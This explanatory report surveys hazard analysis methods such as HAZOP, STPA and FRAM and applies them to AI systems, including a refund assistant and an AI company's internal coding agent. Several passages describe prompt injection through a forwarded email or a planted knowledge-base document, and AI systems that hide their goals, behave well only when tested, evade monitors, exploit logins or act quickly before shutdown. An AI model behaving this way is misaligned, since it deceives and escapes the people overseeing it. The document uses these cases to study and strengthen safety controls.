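Researchers without a full list of a plant's hazards can still check how many of its safeguards a HAZOP identified, because alarms, automatic shutdowns and relief valves appear on the plant's diagrams. *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards and operability (HAZOP) studies* (2025) does this for 16 HAZOPs of similar oil and gas facilities in Indonesia. The share of safeguards recorded in the worksheets varied significantly with the facilitator's experience and with how consistently the team applied the HAZOP method, and it tended to rise when companies repeated their studies.

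A safeguard missing from the worksheet is a useful warning sign. A team that overlooks a relief valve may not have thought hard about high pressure, and an engineer who later reads the worksheet may remove the valve without knowing what it was for. But a team could list every safeguard on the diagram and still miss a hazard that none of them guards against. If companies made the score a target, facilitators could raise it by copying safeguards from the diagram.

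A full worksheet doesn't prove that the search was thorough either, because software can now fill in every cell. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) found that only 19% to 37% of the scenarios language models produced were semantically valid, and that most of the safeguards they proposed were procedures for staff to follow. Newer models would probably do better, but a long worksheet is no longer a reliable sign that people have thought about the plant.

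### Guide words for an AI assistant

A team can apply the same procedure to a service built on AI. Suppose a shop's AI assistant handles refunds by passing customers' requests to a payment tool. The node is the hand-over from the assistant to the tool. The intent is that the assistant sends one instruction, with the right account and amount, when company policy allows a refund and the customer has confirmed it. The entries below are invented.

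| Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The assistant promises a refund but sends no instruction | The model writes a confirmation without using the tool | Confirm only after the tool returns a receipt |
| More | It sends the instruction twice | The tool is slow to reply, so the assistant tries again | Number each refund and have the tool reject repeats |
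| Less | It refunds one item out of three | The model loses track of a long conversation | Compare the amount with the order |
| As well as | It also changes the customer's bank details | A forwarded email contains hidden instructions | Give the assistant no access to bank details |
| Part of | It sends an amount without a currency | The model leaves a field blank | Reject incomplete instructions |
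| Reverse | It charges the customer | The model confuses two similar commands | Give the assistant a tool that can only refund |
| Other than | It pays a different customer | Two customers have the same name | Allow payment only to the account that placed the order |
| Early | It pays before the customer confirms | The model takes a question for a request | Require the customer to press a button |
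| Late | It pays after the customer has cancelled | The instruction waits in a queue | Check the request again before paying |

Most of the safeguards are ordinary software checks outside the model, so a team can get useful results without knowing how the model works internally, as long as the team knows what the model can send and to whom.

The double payment also shows how a team can miss a hazard caused by an interaction. A slow reply is a "late" deviation in the payment tool, and a team studying the tool alone might dismiss it as a nuisance, because it leads to a second payment only when the assistant tries again.

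The team would also have to decide when to repeat the study. For offshore plants, Rushton and colleagues saw little evidence that the size or cost of a modification indicates how much danger it adds. The same is probably true of AI services. The shop might change one line of the assistant's instructions, or its supplier might replace the model, while the payment tool stays the same.

### What if the system has no clear parts or purpose?

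The refund service suits HAZOP because it has a fixed tool and a narrow job, but a general-purpose AI system may have neither. *ARGOS* (2026), a paper on robots that follow spoken or written commands, argues that methods starting from a fixed list of functions fail when users can ask for anything. A robot that can "lift" and "navigate" might carry a cushion or a pan of boiling oil, and the hazard depends on which it carries. Neural networks are also hard to break into components with separate jobs, as *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) points out.

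Several researchers have adapted HAZOP in ways that answer part of this objection. Qi and colleagues find nodes in the process that produces the model. They studied an underwater robot that uses a neural network to recognise its dock, and analysed it at three levels: the whole robot, the network's development, and the network's internal layers. The nodes at the development level include collecting data, labelling images and choosing training settings. The deviation "wrong label" leads to poor recognition, which can send the robot off course.

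They also added guide words such as "perturbed", for data that an attacker has altered. They concede that choosing guide words is subjective, and that two experts may describe the same cause with different words. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016) had already noted that no systematic method exists for adapting guide words to a new field.

*A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems* (Chambers, 2025) introduces other new guide words, such as "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift", and uses them to analyse a self-driving factory vehicle. Britain's workplace safety regulator funded the work but has not adopted it as policy. "Misinterpretation", for example, leads to a scenario in which the vehicle mistakes a shiny floor for open space and hits someone. These words describe known weaknesses of machine learning more directly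 than "more" or "less", but they are also closer to a checklist, because each brings to mind a type of failure that people already recognise.

Chambers also estimates how often the vehicle would hit an object. A navigation error occurs once in ten years, and four safeguards fail with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.1:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001 a year

That is once in a million years, within the target of once in 100,000. But the multiplication assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Chambers warns that the first safeguard, an AI anomaly detector, may share the navigation system's blind spots if both learned from similar data. The second and fourth, a remote override and an emergency stop button, both need an operator to react. If the detector always fails along with the navigation system, and an operator who misses one control also misses the other, only two independent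 safeguards remain. The estimate becomes 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or once in 10,000 years, which is ten times the target rate. Analysts can make this kind of error when they build a model from a hazard worksheet, even if the worksheet is thorough.

Menon and Rainer (2025), in *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*, replace unclear intent with the user's expectations. Their guide words prompt a team to consider what happens if a system does something earlier than the user expects, or with more autonomy. In a trial, five people applied this version to an assistive robot. They ran out of time to finish the grid but still named hazards that the usual lists leave out, including a gradual loss of the user's confidence. The participants believed they would have missed some hazards without the method, though the trial had no comparison group to test this. They found the discussion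 after the guide words most useful.

These adaptations concern machines with a fairly definite job, and Chambers claims only that the approach could help with "simple" AI systems. For a general-purpose model, a team can still treat each connection to the outside world (each tool, database and permission) as a node. That works less well once the model can write and run its own programs, because the team can no longer list what it might do. HAZOP is also a poor fit for misuse, because a model that gives someone excellent help with a cyber attack may be working just as its user intended.

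### Catalogues as a second search

A team that cannot list a system's parts can start from a list of possible problems. Planners of underground stores for nuclear waste have long done this, because they must consider many thousands of years in which hardly anyone will be monitoring the site. They use catalogues of features (such as a crack in the rock), events (an earthquake) and processes (the slow corrosion of a container). Analysts either include each entry in their model or write down why they left it out, so reviewers can challenge the reason for each omission.

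The nearest equivalent for AI is the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that brings together risks from many published lists. Checking a risk model against it would show whether the modellers had overlooked a risk that other people already knew about, but could not reveal one missing from all the published lists.

A team should write its own list of hazards before opening the catalogue. NOPSEMA recommends checklists only as a final check, because they may omit hazards specific to a site and do not encourage original thinking. The fault tree experiments by Fischhoff and colleagues also support this order, since people who saw an incomplete list gave too little weight to what was missing.

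Catalogues also go out of date. *Taxonomy of Risks on Automated Fact-Checking Systems Considering its Propagation* (2026) describes a set of guide words for machine learning that its researchers drew up in 2021, shortly before generative AI came into wide use. They now think the guide words cannot capture the risks of generative AI.

Wisakanto and colleagues try to make a catalogue less dependent on past experience. In their aspect-oriented hazard analysis, assessors work through four categories:

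- capabilities, such as planning
- domain knowledge, such as expertise in biology
- affordances, meaning the access and surroundings that let the system act, such as an internet connection
- impact domains, meaning the people, institutions or parts of nature that could suffer harm

Each category divides into groups, then individual aspects, then clusters of hazards, then single hazards. The upper levels are meant to be comprehensive, but the single hazards are only examples, so assessors must add others relevant to the system they are assessing.

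The assessors imagine each aspect at the highest level plausible for the system, while holding the others fixed, and consider what new harm becomes possible. They also look at pairs of aspects, because some may be more dangerous in combination. For example, network access and detailed knowledge of computer security may each do little damage without the other.

The assessors look for harm from incompetence, where a system fails at something people want, and also from competence, where it succeeds at something they don't want. Including competence covers the hazards that HAZOP misses in systems that work as intended, and Wisakanto and colleagues expect these hazards to cause more harm than incompetence.

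The assessors then trace paths in both directions. Working forwards, they might start with an assistant's ability to read outside documents. In one of the paper's examples, an attacker plants a document in the assistant's knowledge base. The assistant later retrieves it, follows its hidden instructions and sends private data to an outsider. Working backwards, the assessors start with a harm and look for what it would require. For the refund service, the harm might be thousands of wrong payments in one night. That would require something that affects every conversation at once, such as a false entry in the shop's refund policy, which the assistant consults each time. A team studying one refund at a time could easily miss this.

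The method's designers acknowledge that it gives up depth for breadth. They consider a complete list of harms impossible, so they aim to sample the possibilities widely. Assessors must therefore choose which paths to develop, and the designers ask them to favour those that seem most severe, guided partly by the literature and prominent threat models. This could lead assessors back to the familiar risks the method is meant to get beyond. In 2025 the tool was an early spreadsheet version that had only begun user testing, so it was too soon to know how many hazards it helps people find.

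### What the analyst still decides

A HAZOP team's choice of nodes affects which hazards it can find. If the team treats the assistant and the payment tool as a single node, the slow reply and the second attempt both happen inside it, and applying the guide words won't reveal them. Smaller nodes reveal more but take longer to analyze. An analyst can therefore shorten the list of hazards by drawing large nodes and give the budget as the reason.

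The wording of the intent can matter even more. Suppose the shop's policy is to refund anything under $50 without proof, and it loses $400,000 when criminals make 10,000 false claims of $40 each. Those payments are deviations if the intent is to pay refunds that customers are owed, but not if it is to pay refunds that "company policy allows", as in the example above. The designers usually know the intent best, but they may not want to describe it in a way that makes their own policy a hazard.

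The team must also decide which deviations are credible. The New South Wales Department of Planning allows teams to reject causes that are too unlikely to matter, and without such a rule a study would never end. But according to NOPSEMA, major accidents usually result from a combination of factors, and in some cases the operators had dismissed the combination as "non-credible". NOPSEMA adds that people often judge an event unlikely because they assume the existing safeguards work well.

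Rushton and colleagues argue that about fifteen years of satisfactory operation is too little evidence to rule out rare failures. By the 3/T rule from the first section, fifteen years without an event shows only that it probably happens less than once every five years. Most AI services have a much shorter record, which may come from an earlier model.

Reviewers can question these judgements only if the team writes them down. The department accepts that most teams will record just the key findings, and only a minority of the companies in Rushton and colleagues' survey recorded every guide word. Recording less saves time, but it removes the evidence a reviewer would need to detect a motivated structural choice. A developer who wants a short list of scenarios can get one by dismissing the awkward ones as not credible, so the record should include each deviation the team dismissed and the reason.

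## How does STPA find hazards when no part has failed, and what has it shown about AI?

The shop's refund assistant could pay a customer twice without anything breaking. The payment tool was slow but worked, and the assistant tried again because its designers had set it up to retry. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed a theory called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) to explain accidents like this. In her view, accidents happen when nothing keeps a system within safe limits, and a broken part is only one possible reason. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is the hazard analysis method based on this theory. The aviation, defence and car industries use it widely, and several groups have now tried it on AI.

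### Accidents without a broken part

In their handbook for analysts, Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that used engines to slow its descent. Its software had to shut the engines down when sensors on the legs detected touchdown. The sensors also gave false signals whenever the legs unfolded, which was normal for such sensors, but nobody had written this into the software's requirements. The software registered a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the ground, although the sensors, software and engines were all working as specified.

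*A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026) analyses a 2014 explosion at a Shell chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. Operators were warming up a reactor with a liquid that everyone believed could not react with the catalyst inside. Tests had once shown this, but nobody had repeated them after the catalyst's composition changed. The liquid and the catalyst reacted and produced gas. Meanwhile, the liquid in a connected vessel rose too high, and an automatic system closed the outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, where the plant burns off waste gas. This also trapped the gas, and the pressure rose too fast for the relief valves. An analyst could have correctly estimated how often the automatic system would fail to close the outlet and still missed this accident, because it happened when the system did close the outlet.

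Leveson and Thomas argue that traditional methods cannot identify causes of accidents that don't involve a failed part, because these methods divide a system into parts, study each part separately and then combine the results. This works if the parts behave the same way together as they do alone. Software makes that less likely because it lets engineers connect many more parts. It can also cause an accident by doing what its designers intended, but at the wrong moment.

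"Cannot" is probably too strong, because an analyst could write "outlet closes while gas is building up" in a fault tree. But an analyst looking for failures has no particular reason to think of it.

### The four steps

An STPA analyst describes a system as a set of control loops. In each loop, a controller, which may be a person, a program or a department, gives commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller chooses its commands using a process model, which is its current picture of the process. This may be a pilot's beliefs or a program's stored values. If the model is wrong, a sensible rule can produce a dangerous command, as it did on the Mars lander.

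1. The analyst lists the losses that the people with a stake in the system want to prevent, then the hazards. A hazard here is a state of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions, such as an aircraft coming too close to objects on the ground. Leveson and Thomas advise keeping to about seven to ten. Turning each hazard around gives a safety constraint: the aircraft must keep its distance.
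2. The analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. Air traffic controllers might be at the top, then the pilots, the automatic systems and finally the brakes. Arrows pointing down are commands and arrows pointing up are feedback.
3. For each command, the analyst looks for contexts in which it would lead to a hazard. These are the unsafe control actions.
4. The analyst works out how each unsafe control action could come about, and how a safe command could go wrong on its way to the process. The results are called loss scenarios.

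A command can be unsafe in four ways. The aircraft examples below come from the handbook, and the refund examples are invented.

| Type | Aircraft's automatic brakes | Shop's refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | No braking after landing | No refund, although the customer is owed one |
| Given | Braking during take-off | A second refund after the first has gone through |
| Too early, too late or out of order | Braking begins too long after touchdown | A refund before the customer confirms |
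| Stopped too soon or applied too long | Braking stops while the aircraft is still too fast | Does not apply, because a refund is a single instruction |

To find the causes in step 4, analysts can use a scheme from Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*. It sorts scenarios by where in the loop things go wrong. For the double refund, the four classes might be:

- The assistant receives a receipt for the first payment but pays again anyway.
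- The receipt is late or missing, so the assistant pays again.
- The assistant sends one instruction, but the network delivers it twice.
- One instruction arrives, but the payment tool pays twice.

The receipt is an arrow on the diagram, so the analyst has to consider what the assistant will do if the receipt comes late. A HAZOP of the payment tool alone could miss this.

Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action provably complete. It is hard to think of a fifth, but the proof covers only the types. The analyst must still identify the contexts, such as a wet runway where the wheels don't spin and the brake controller gets no sign that the aircraft has landed. As with HAZOP's guide words, a reviewer can check that every command has an entry for all four types, but not that the contexts and causes are complete.

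STPA does remove one kind of discretion by requiring analysts to record an unsafe command even if a safeguard already exists, because the safeguard may not work in the worst case. This makes their list longer.

### A coding agent inside an AI company

In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied STPA to a company that develops advanced AI and uses it internally as a coding agent, which writes and runs software with limited supervision. They were concerned that people might lose the ability to restrict, check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

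The company is a generic one that the researchers constructed from documents published by Anthropic, OpenAI and others. They assumed that it already had reasonable safeguards. Automated systems monitor the agent, people review its code before it enters the shared codebase, and some agents run in restricted environments. Employees can also report worrying behaviour.

The analysis starts from six losses to the company: intellectual property, adherence to its own ethical and safety policies, reputation, revenue, legal standing, and human control over its code and infrastructure. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately left out deaths and damage outside the company, treating society as a separate, higher-level system to keep the analysis manageable. The sample list in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, by contrast, begins with loss of life and injury. A company that adopted the six losses unchanged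 could trace a dangerous command to lost revenue but not to the death of someone outside the company.

The control structure has three controllers: software engineers, a safety and security oversight team, and the agent. The engineers and the oversight team both give commands to the agent, which acts on the codebase. The three controllers have seven commands in total, including stopping the agent, changing its permissions and writing code. The researchers found 22 ways these commands could be unsafe.

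One of their eight hazards is that the safeguards do not match the agent's actual capabilities or autonomy. This might happen if the company switched to a more capable model but kept the monitors it had set up for the old one. One unsafe control action they trace to this hazard is a stop command that the oversight team sends after the agent has already produced something harmful. One reason they give for the delay is slow procedure, where the team correctly sees that it should stop the agent but company rules make it wait for a decision. Another is delayed feedback, where a warning to the team is stuck in a queue.

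In either case, the monitor, the team and the stop command may all have worked correctly. The fault is in the design, which allows more delay than is safe. The safety constraint for a related hazard requires the company to detect and intervene faster than the agent can do anything that affects safety.

Some invented figures show how an analyst could use this. Suppose a warning takes 30 minutes to reach the team, approval takes 45 minutes and the stop itself takes one minute, for a total of 76 minutes. If harmful code goes live after 40 minutes, the team is too late. Removing the approval step would cut the total to 31 minutes, which is fast enough, but only making the warning instant would still leave 46 minutes. A test of the stop command alone would show that it works in one minute but would miss the delays before it.

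The 30-minute delay is realistic. Carlucci and colleagues take a similar figure from OpenAI's description of its monitoring, counted from the end of an interaction. Agents work on some tasks for hours or a whole day, so a warning about something done early in a task might come much later.

Their full table lists two more causes of a late stop. The important alert may get lost among routine ones, or other automated systems may already have picked up the harmful code by the time the command arrives. In the second case, a faster stop may not help much, and the company would need a way to undo what had spread.

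### Duties without a named owner

STPA needs a diagram of who controls what, and outsiders can draw one only from what companies publish. Carlucci and colleagues therefore also used System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), a related method for checking an early description of how a system is supposed to run. They combined the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with other company reports and with Californian and European law. They then looked for gaps in the control loops, such as a command that nobody gives or a decision-maker who receives no feedback.

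This produced about 50 points on which the combined description was incomplete or inconsistent. The sources describe monitoring and code review in some detail but are much vaguer about who sets policy. Four duties have no named owner:

- maintaining the policy on which sensitive resources the AI may use
- assessing catastrophic risk from internal use and writing the quarterly summaries that California requires
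- pausing, restricting or rerouting the AI's work if confidence in it falls
- reporting safety incidents to the regulator

The researchers also found no named owner for the rules behind several safeguards, such as the list of commands the agent may run without asking. People and programs check each code change separately, but nobody is explicitly assigned to check the combined effect of all the changes and exceptions.

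Another of their findings is less convincing. They report that a named official can expand the use of a model before a full audit, while nobody has a matching power to reduce it. Yet in their own table, the executive in charge of safety can "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The sources may say too little about how that power works, but the table does not support the claim that nobody has it.

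Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that a duty with no owner in public documents may well have one inside the company, but they show that outsiders can't check. A regulator could settle many of these points with little effort by asking each company for the name of the person responsible and what information that person receives, and a company's failure to answer would confirm the gap.

### How working safeguards can wear down

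An organisation can assign every duty to someone and still become less safe as people adjust to daily pressures. To study this, the team used a third method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). An analyst using FRAM describes the work as a set of connected activities whose quality varies from day to day, then considers what would happen if the quality of several activities were low but still acceptable at the same time.

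Carlucci and colleagues modelled six activities, including writing code with the agent, reviewing it, monitoring the agent and setting policy. They found four ways in which safeguards could lose their value:

- Safeguards loosen together. Staff grant exceptions, delete monitoring rules that never catch anything, and review more code in the same number of hours. Each decision is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures and weaken control.
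- The company replaces the model overnight, while the monitors are still set up for the old one.
- The agent's own work fills the codebase, including the tests and documentation. Any systematic errors it makes then become part of the standard by which people judge its later work.
- Reviewers read the agent's explanation before or alongside its code. They end up checking that the code fits the explanation, when they should be judging it independently.

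The overnight replacement is sudden, but the others can build up unnoticed. When safeguards loosen together, the effects multiply. Suppose four independent checks each miss one harmful change in ten. Then one in 10,000 gets past all four (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001). If a growing workload makes each check miss three in ten, 81 in 10,000 get past all four (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0081). That is 81 times as many, although each check's miss rate has only tripled.

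The team discarded two other patterns. One was information leaking as a side effect of the agent's work, which seemed unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. The other was a decline in the monitoring software itself, which turned out to be an ordinary software quality problem. Few hazard analyses report what the analysts discarded, but doing so helps readers judge how strict they were with the patterns they kept.

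Analysts are supposed to use FRAM on work they have observed. Carlucci and colleagues had only documents, which describe how companies intend the work to go, so their four patterns are predictions that they don't claim to have confirmed at any company. Checking the patterns would require internal records, such as the number of exceptions in force, the amount of code each reviewer handles and the time between an alert and a response. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that companies publish summaries of these figures and give the full data to an auditor in confidence.

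FRAM also assumes that people and machines are doing their best in imperfect conditions. An AI agent that deliberately evaded its monitors would violate this assumption. Drift would then be only part of the problem, because the agent could look for the weakest safeguard and exploit it. STPA does not rely on this assumption, and the team's STPA results include false feedback and an agent that acts rapidly just before it is shut down.

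### Why the hazards are not ranked

Carlucci and colleagues identify eight hazards, 22 unsafe control actions and 35 general types of loss scenario, but decline to rank them by importance. Ranking them by likelihood and severity would require incident records and estimates of consequences, which AI companies don't publish. Carlucci and colleagues think scores based on public documents would give a false impression of precision, so they leave the ranking to people inside a company who have the data.

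Leveson and Thomas suggest another way to rank results, by the seriousness of the losses they lead to. This requires no probabilities, but it would hardly help here because nearly all the hazards would tie for first place. Seven of the eight can lead to a loss of human control over the company's systems, which the researchers consider the most distinctive loss in this setting.

This caution is reasonable, but it leaves the developer to decide which scenarios to address first. A company that can afford only three improvements has to rank the scenarios, and it may prefer to put those that are expensive to fix at the bottom. An outside auditor could reduce this risk by asking for the ranking and the evidence behind it.

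Leveson objects more deeply to ranking by probability because she rejects the usual definition of risk in terms of probability and severity. Under STAMP, risk depends on how well the controls keep a system within its limits. She and Thomas argue that software and people don't fail at random the way worn-out valves do, so analysts can't give them meaningful failure rates. This seems only partly right. The shop's assistant may pay twice whenever the tool is slow, which isn't random, but the shop can still count how often the tool is slow.

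STPA helps an analyst answer two of Kaplan and Garrick's three questions, namely what can go wrong and what kind of loss would follow. It does not estimate how likely the loss is, so it cannot show whether a system meets a numerical risk limit.

### Other uses of STPA on AI

Before the coding agent study, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, had drawn up a table of reasons why people might lose control of an AI system. Fillingham worked on both papers. The table follows the control loop, and analysts can use its entries as prompts in the fourth step of STPA:

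| Part of the loop | Examples of what could go wrong |
|---|---|
| How people decide | They depend on the AI too much to switch it off, or they relax the rules because nothing bad has happened yet |
| What people believe about the AI | They underestimate its abilities, or they trust tests in which it behaved well only because it could tell it was being tested |
| The AI and the work it does | It pursues different goals and follows commands only when they don't get in the way |
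| Links between people and the AI | It exploits the login system so that a genuine command looks like an impostor's |

Several of these causes concern human motives, which an analyst studying only the AI model would probably overlook. But the table covers only a simple arrangement in which people supervise an AI system already in use. It leaves out training, groups of AI agents, and managers or regulators higher up. Barrett and colleagues tried the table on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI to look for bomb threats in chat messages, and found it straightforward to apply. They had written the table themselves, so this is weak evidence of how easily others could use it.

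They say that no hazard analysis method is guaranteed to find every route to a loss of control, and they leave open whether theirs would work for AI with abilities well beyond today's. If people could not control such a system at all, there would be no effective control structure to draw. Barrett and colleagues suggest that trying might still be useful, because it could show designers that they should not build the system.

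In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three real uses of AI: a Dutch system that warns doctors of possible blood poisoning in premature babies, a Canadian project to let AI set insulin doses for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use to plan videos. They found that the steps of STPA carry over to AI but need adjusting for different kinds of AI. A simple statistical formula that advises a doctor is much easier to analyse than an image generator, whose output could be almost anything.

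STPA's first step, identifying losses, changes the most when the method is applied to AI. People disagree about which effects of an image generator are harmful, whereas everyone agrees that an aircraft should not crash. Rismani and colleagues therefore define a loss as a violation of something that a stakeholder values. This lets the analyst include harms other than injury and damage, but the list of losses then depends heavily on which stakeholders are consulted. If nobody asks the illustrators whose work an image generator might replace, their losses will not be on the list.

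The researchers say that STPA reveals hazards that build up from separate small problems, includes social causes of harm, links each harm to someone who can reduce it, and supports monitoring after release. They were reflecting on their own analyses, and their access to information varied a good deal. For the baby monitor they had one preliminary meeting and a published paper, while for the insulin project they met two researchers every month for eight months.

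Carlucci and colleagues, by contrast, say they could use STPA almost unchanged. The difference probably comes from how closely each team looked at the AI. Carlucci's team shows the coding agent as a single box in its diagram, and most of its analysis concerns the people and procedures around the agent. *From Silos to Systems* also covers how developers build the AI system. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts the method to AI trained by trial and error, examines the technology more closely. It concludes that the steps need reinterpreting, because such a system learns its behaviour and has no engineered components that correspond to the steps. STPA seems easier to apply to the organisation around an AI system than to the system itself.

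### How much depends on the analyst

Two STPA teams studying the same company would probably draw different diagrams. Carlucci and colleagues say this too, and call their results one defensible application of the method. In their paper, for example, the control structure for STPA has three controllers, while the one for STECA has 15 because it separates the monitors, filters, reviewers and officials that the STPA diagram combines. If an automated filter discards a warning before a human auditor sees it, an analyst using the three-controller diagram can examine this only as a general failure of feedback.

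The later steps also involve judgement. The team links the late stop command to three hazards, but not to what looks like the closest match, the hazard that the agent works faster than people can detect and intervene. The team also lists no case in which a more trusted model's output replaces the agent's too late, although a replacement that arrives after the harmful code has gone live would seem just as useless as a late stop. Other analysts might disagree on both points. Because the team published its tables, readers can find these choices and question them.

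Leveson and Thomas say that mistakes about who controls whom rarely change the results much. If an analyst mislabels a command as feedback, the third step will skip it, but the fourth step covers missing and delayed feedback and should lead to the same scenario. This doesn't work if the analyst leaves a controller off the diagram altogether, because there is then no arrow to examine in either step.

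Thomas says that his newer procedure for the fourth step gives more consistent results and depends less on who does the analysis. He also reports that it has always found scenarios that people had overlooked. These are observations from tutorial slides by one of the method's developers, and he gives no measure of agreement between teams. If he is right, earlier STPA studies were less complete than they appeared.

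A benchmark exercise like ASSURANCE would show how large the differences are, particularly if the organiser compared the teams' diagrams before the teams started on the scenarios.

### Using the results in a quantitative model

STPA produces scenarios without probabilities, and quantitative modellers need scenarios to which they can attach probabilities, so the two could work together. It would not be easy for loss of control. Carlucci and colleagues considered a quantitative approach and rejected it. They point out that nobody has an established way of splitting such events into steps, that no catastrophic case has happened from which to calculate a rate, and that tests of what an AI system is inclined to do are still immature. But analysts who already have a quantitative model can use STPA results to check its structure. For each loss scenario, they can look for one of four situations:

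1. The model has a matching pathway or step, so no change is needed.
2. The model has no such step, but one of its numbers already includes the effect. The analyst should confirm this in the source of the number, as readers of the ASSURANCE fault trees had to do.
3. The scenario is outside the model's boundary. The analyst should write down why.
4. The scenario is missing, and the analyst should add a pathway, a step or a dependency.

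Take an invented model of a company whose coding agent proposes 100 harmful changes a year. A human reviewer misses 10% of them. A monitor flags 90%, and the model assumes that the company stops every change that the monitor flags. The expected number of changes that cause damage is

100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 a year

The late stop command reveals a missing step, because a flag helps only if someone acts on it in time. Suppose the company manages this for 60% of the flagged changes. The chance of stopping a harmful change through monitoring is then 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so monitoring fails 46% of the time, and the result becomes

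100 × 0.1 × 0.46 = 4.6 a year

The 90% for the monitor was correct. The FRAM results suggest a further correction. If the agent's explanations lead reviewers to miss 30% of harmful changes instead of 10%, the figure rises to 13.8 a year. If the explanations also mislead the monitor, the two checks are not independent and even 13.8 is too low.

Analysts who use STPA results in a risk model can count the same harm twice, because several unsafe control actions can share a cause and one accident can involve several of them. The coding agent study, for example, lists slow procedure as a reason for three different unsafe control actions. Adding a pathway to the model for each would overstate the risk. Analysts therefore need to regroup the results into separate sequences of events before adding up their probabilities.

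Where the analyst draws the system boundary can affect whether STPA reveals a missing scenario. In the fraud model from the first section, the analyst had overlooked attacks on a shared payment provider. If the provider were on the control diagram, its command to release a payment would be an obvious candidate for an unsafe control action, since a criminal might have forged the request. But Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to draw the boundary around the parts the system's designers can control. A company does not control its payment provider, so an analyst for one of the victims could follow this advice and leave the provider out. An analyst for a financial regulator with authority over both the company and the provider would have reason to include it.

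## Does any one hazard analysis method find more than the others?

STPA's developers, Leveson and Thomas, say in their 2018 handbook that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the scenarios the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They name no studies, but refer readers to presentations from MIT's own STPA workshops.

Leveson was more careful in 2026. She still considers STPA much more effective for complex systems that depend on software, but she acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP exist. She adds that the published ones were often unfair to STPA, because the HAZOP teams usually knew their method well while the STPA teams were often beginners. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) raise the opposite concern in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, pointing out that people who had helped to develop STPA also carried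 out the earlier comparisons with methods such as FMEA.

### Three methods and 21 students

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists a system's components and the ways each could fail, then works out what each failure would do to the whole system.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared FMEA, fault trees and STPA at the University of Stuttgart. They divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Every group used each method once, on the software for a different system each time (train doors, anti-lock brakes or aircraft collision warnings). For each method, the students had two hours of training, then two hours to list safety requirements for the software, such as keeping the doors shut while the train is moving.

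| Method | Average share of all requirements reported | Average share of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner conclude that STPA seems the most thorough of the three but takes the longest. The extra time could explain much of its lead over FMEA. The STPA groups supplied about 44 of every 100 requirements and the FMEA groups about 33. If the FMEA groups had kept the same pace for 116 minutes, they would have supplied about 40. But they had the same two-hour session and stopped early, perhaps because they ran out of failures to list.

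The first column, which the researchers call "recall", measures a share of only the requirements that the groups reported. Recall usually means the share of everything there is to find, but nobody knows how many requirements every group missed. The three averages add up to 100%, which would happen if no two groups reported the same requirement or, more plausibly, if the researchers counted a repeated requirement each time it appeared. The column therefore compares the lengths of the lists and cannot show whether the STPA groups found what the others found.

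A method can also produce a longer list without finding more hazards. STPA analysts ask four questions about each command, so they might write one requirement against opening a train's doors too early and another against opening them while the train is moving. An FMEA group might cover both with a single line.

Each group handed in one list per session, so the experiment produced only nine lists, three for each method. The differences in length were statistically significant, but three lists are little evidence for a general claim about a method.

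The students were also beginners with only two hours of training. Google, which teaches STPA to its engineers, found that even a two-day workshop was too short for most people to learn to draw a useful control diagram. Experts might therefore find more with STPA than the students did. They might also find more with FMEA, because it gives so little guidance on finding failures that the analyst has to know the technology well.

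### Two analysts and one braking system

Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA and FMEA by having experienced analysts apply them to a car's collision avoidance system. The system detects an obstacle, warns the driver, and applies the brakes if the driver doesn't react. Sulaman had already analysed it with STPA for an earlier study. Beer then analysed it with FMEA, using the same documents but without seeing Sulaman's results. The two analyses took about the same time.

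Sulaman found 22 hazards with STPA and Beer found 21 with FMEA. The paper reports that 13 hazards were found by both methods, nine only by STPA and eight only by FMEA. But two of the STPA hazards were broad enough to match two FMEA hazards each, so Beer's 13 shared hazards correspond to only 11 of Sulaman's. Counting each of those broad hazards once gives 11 shared hazards, 11 found only by STPA and eight found only by FMEA, for a total of 30.

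FMEA therefore missed 11 of the 30 known hazards and STPA missed eight, not all of them minor. In FMEA, the analyst scores each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the scores. STPA missed a software fault that stops the brakes from switching from automatic to manual control, which Beer scored at 5 × 4 × 4 = 80. No other hazard on his list scored higher. STPA also missed an attacker who imitates one of the car's measuring devices, which Beer scored at 5 × 1 × 3 = 15.

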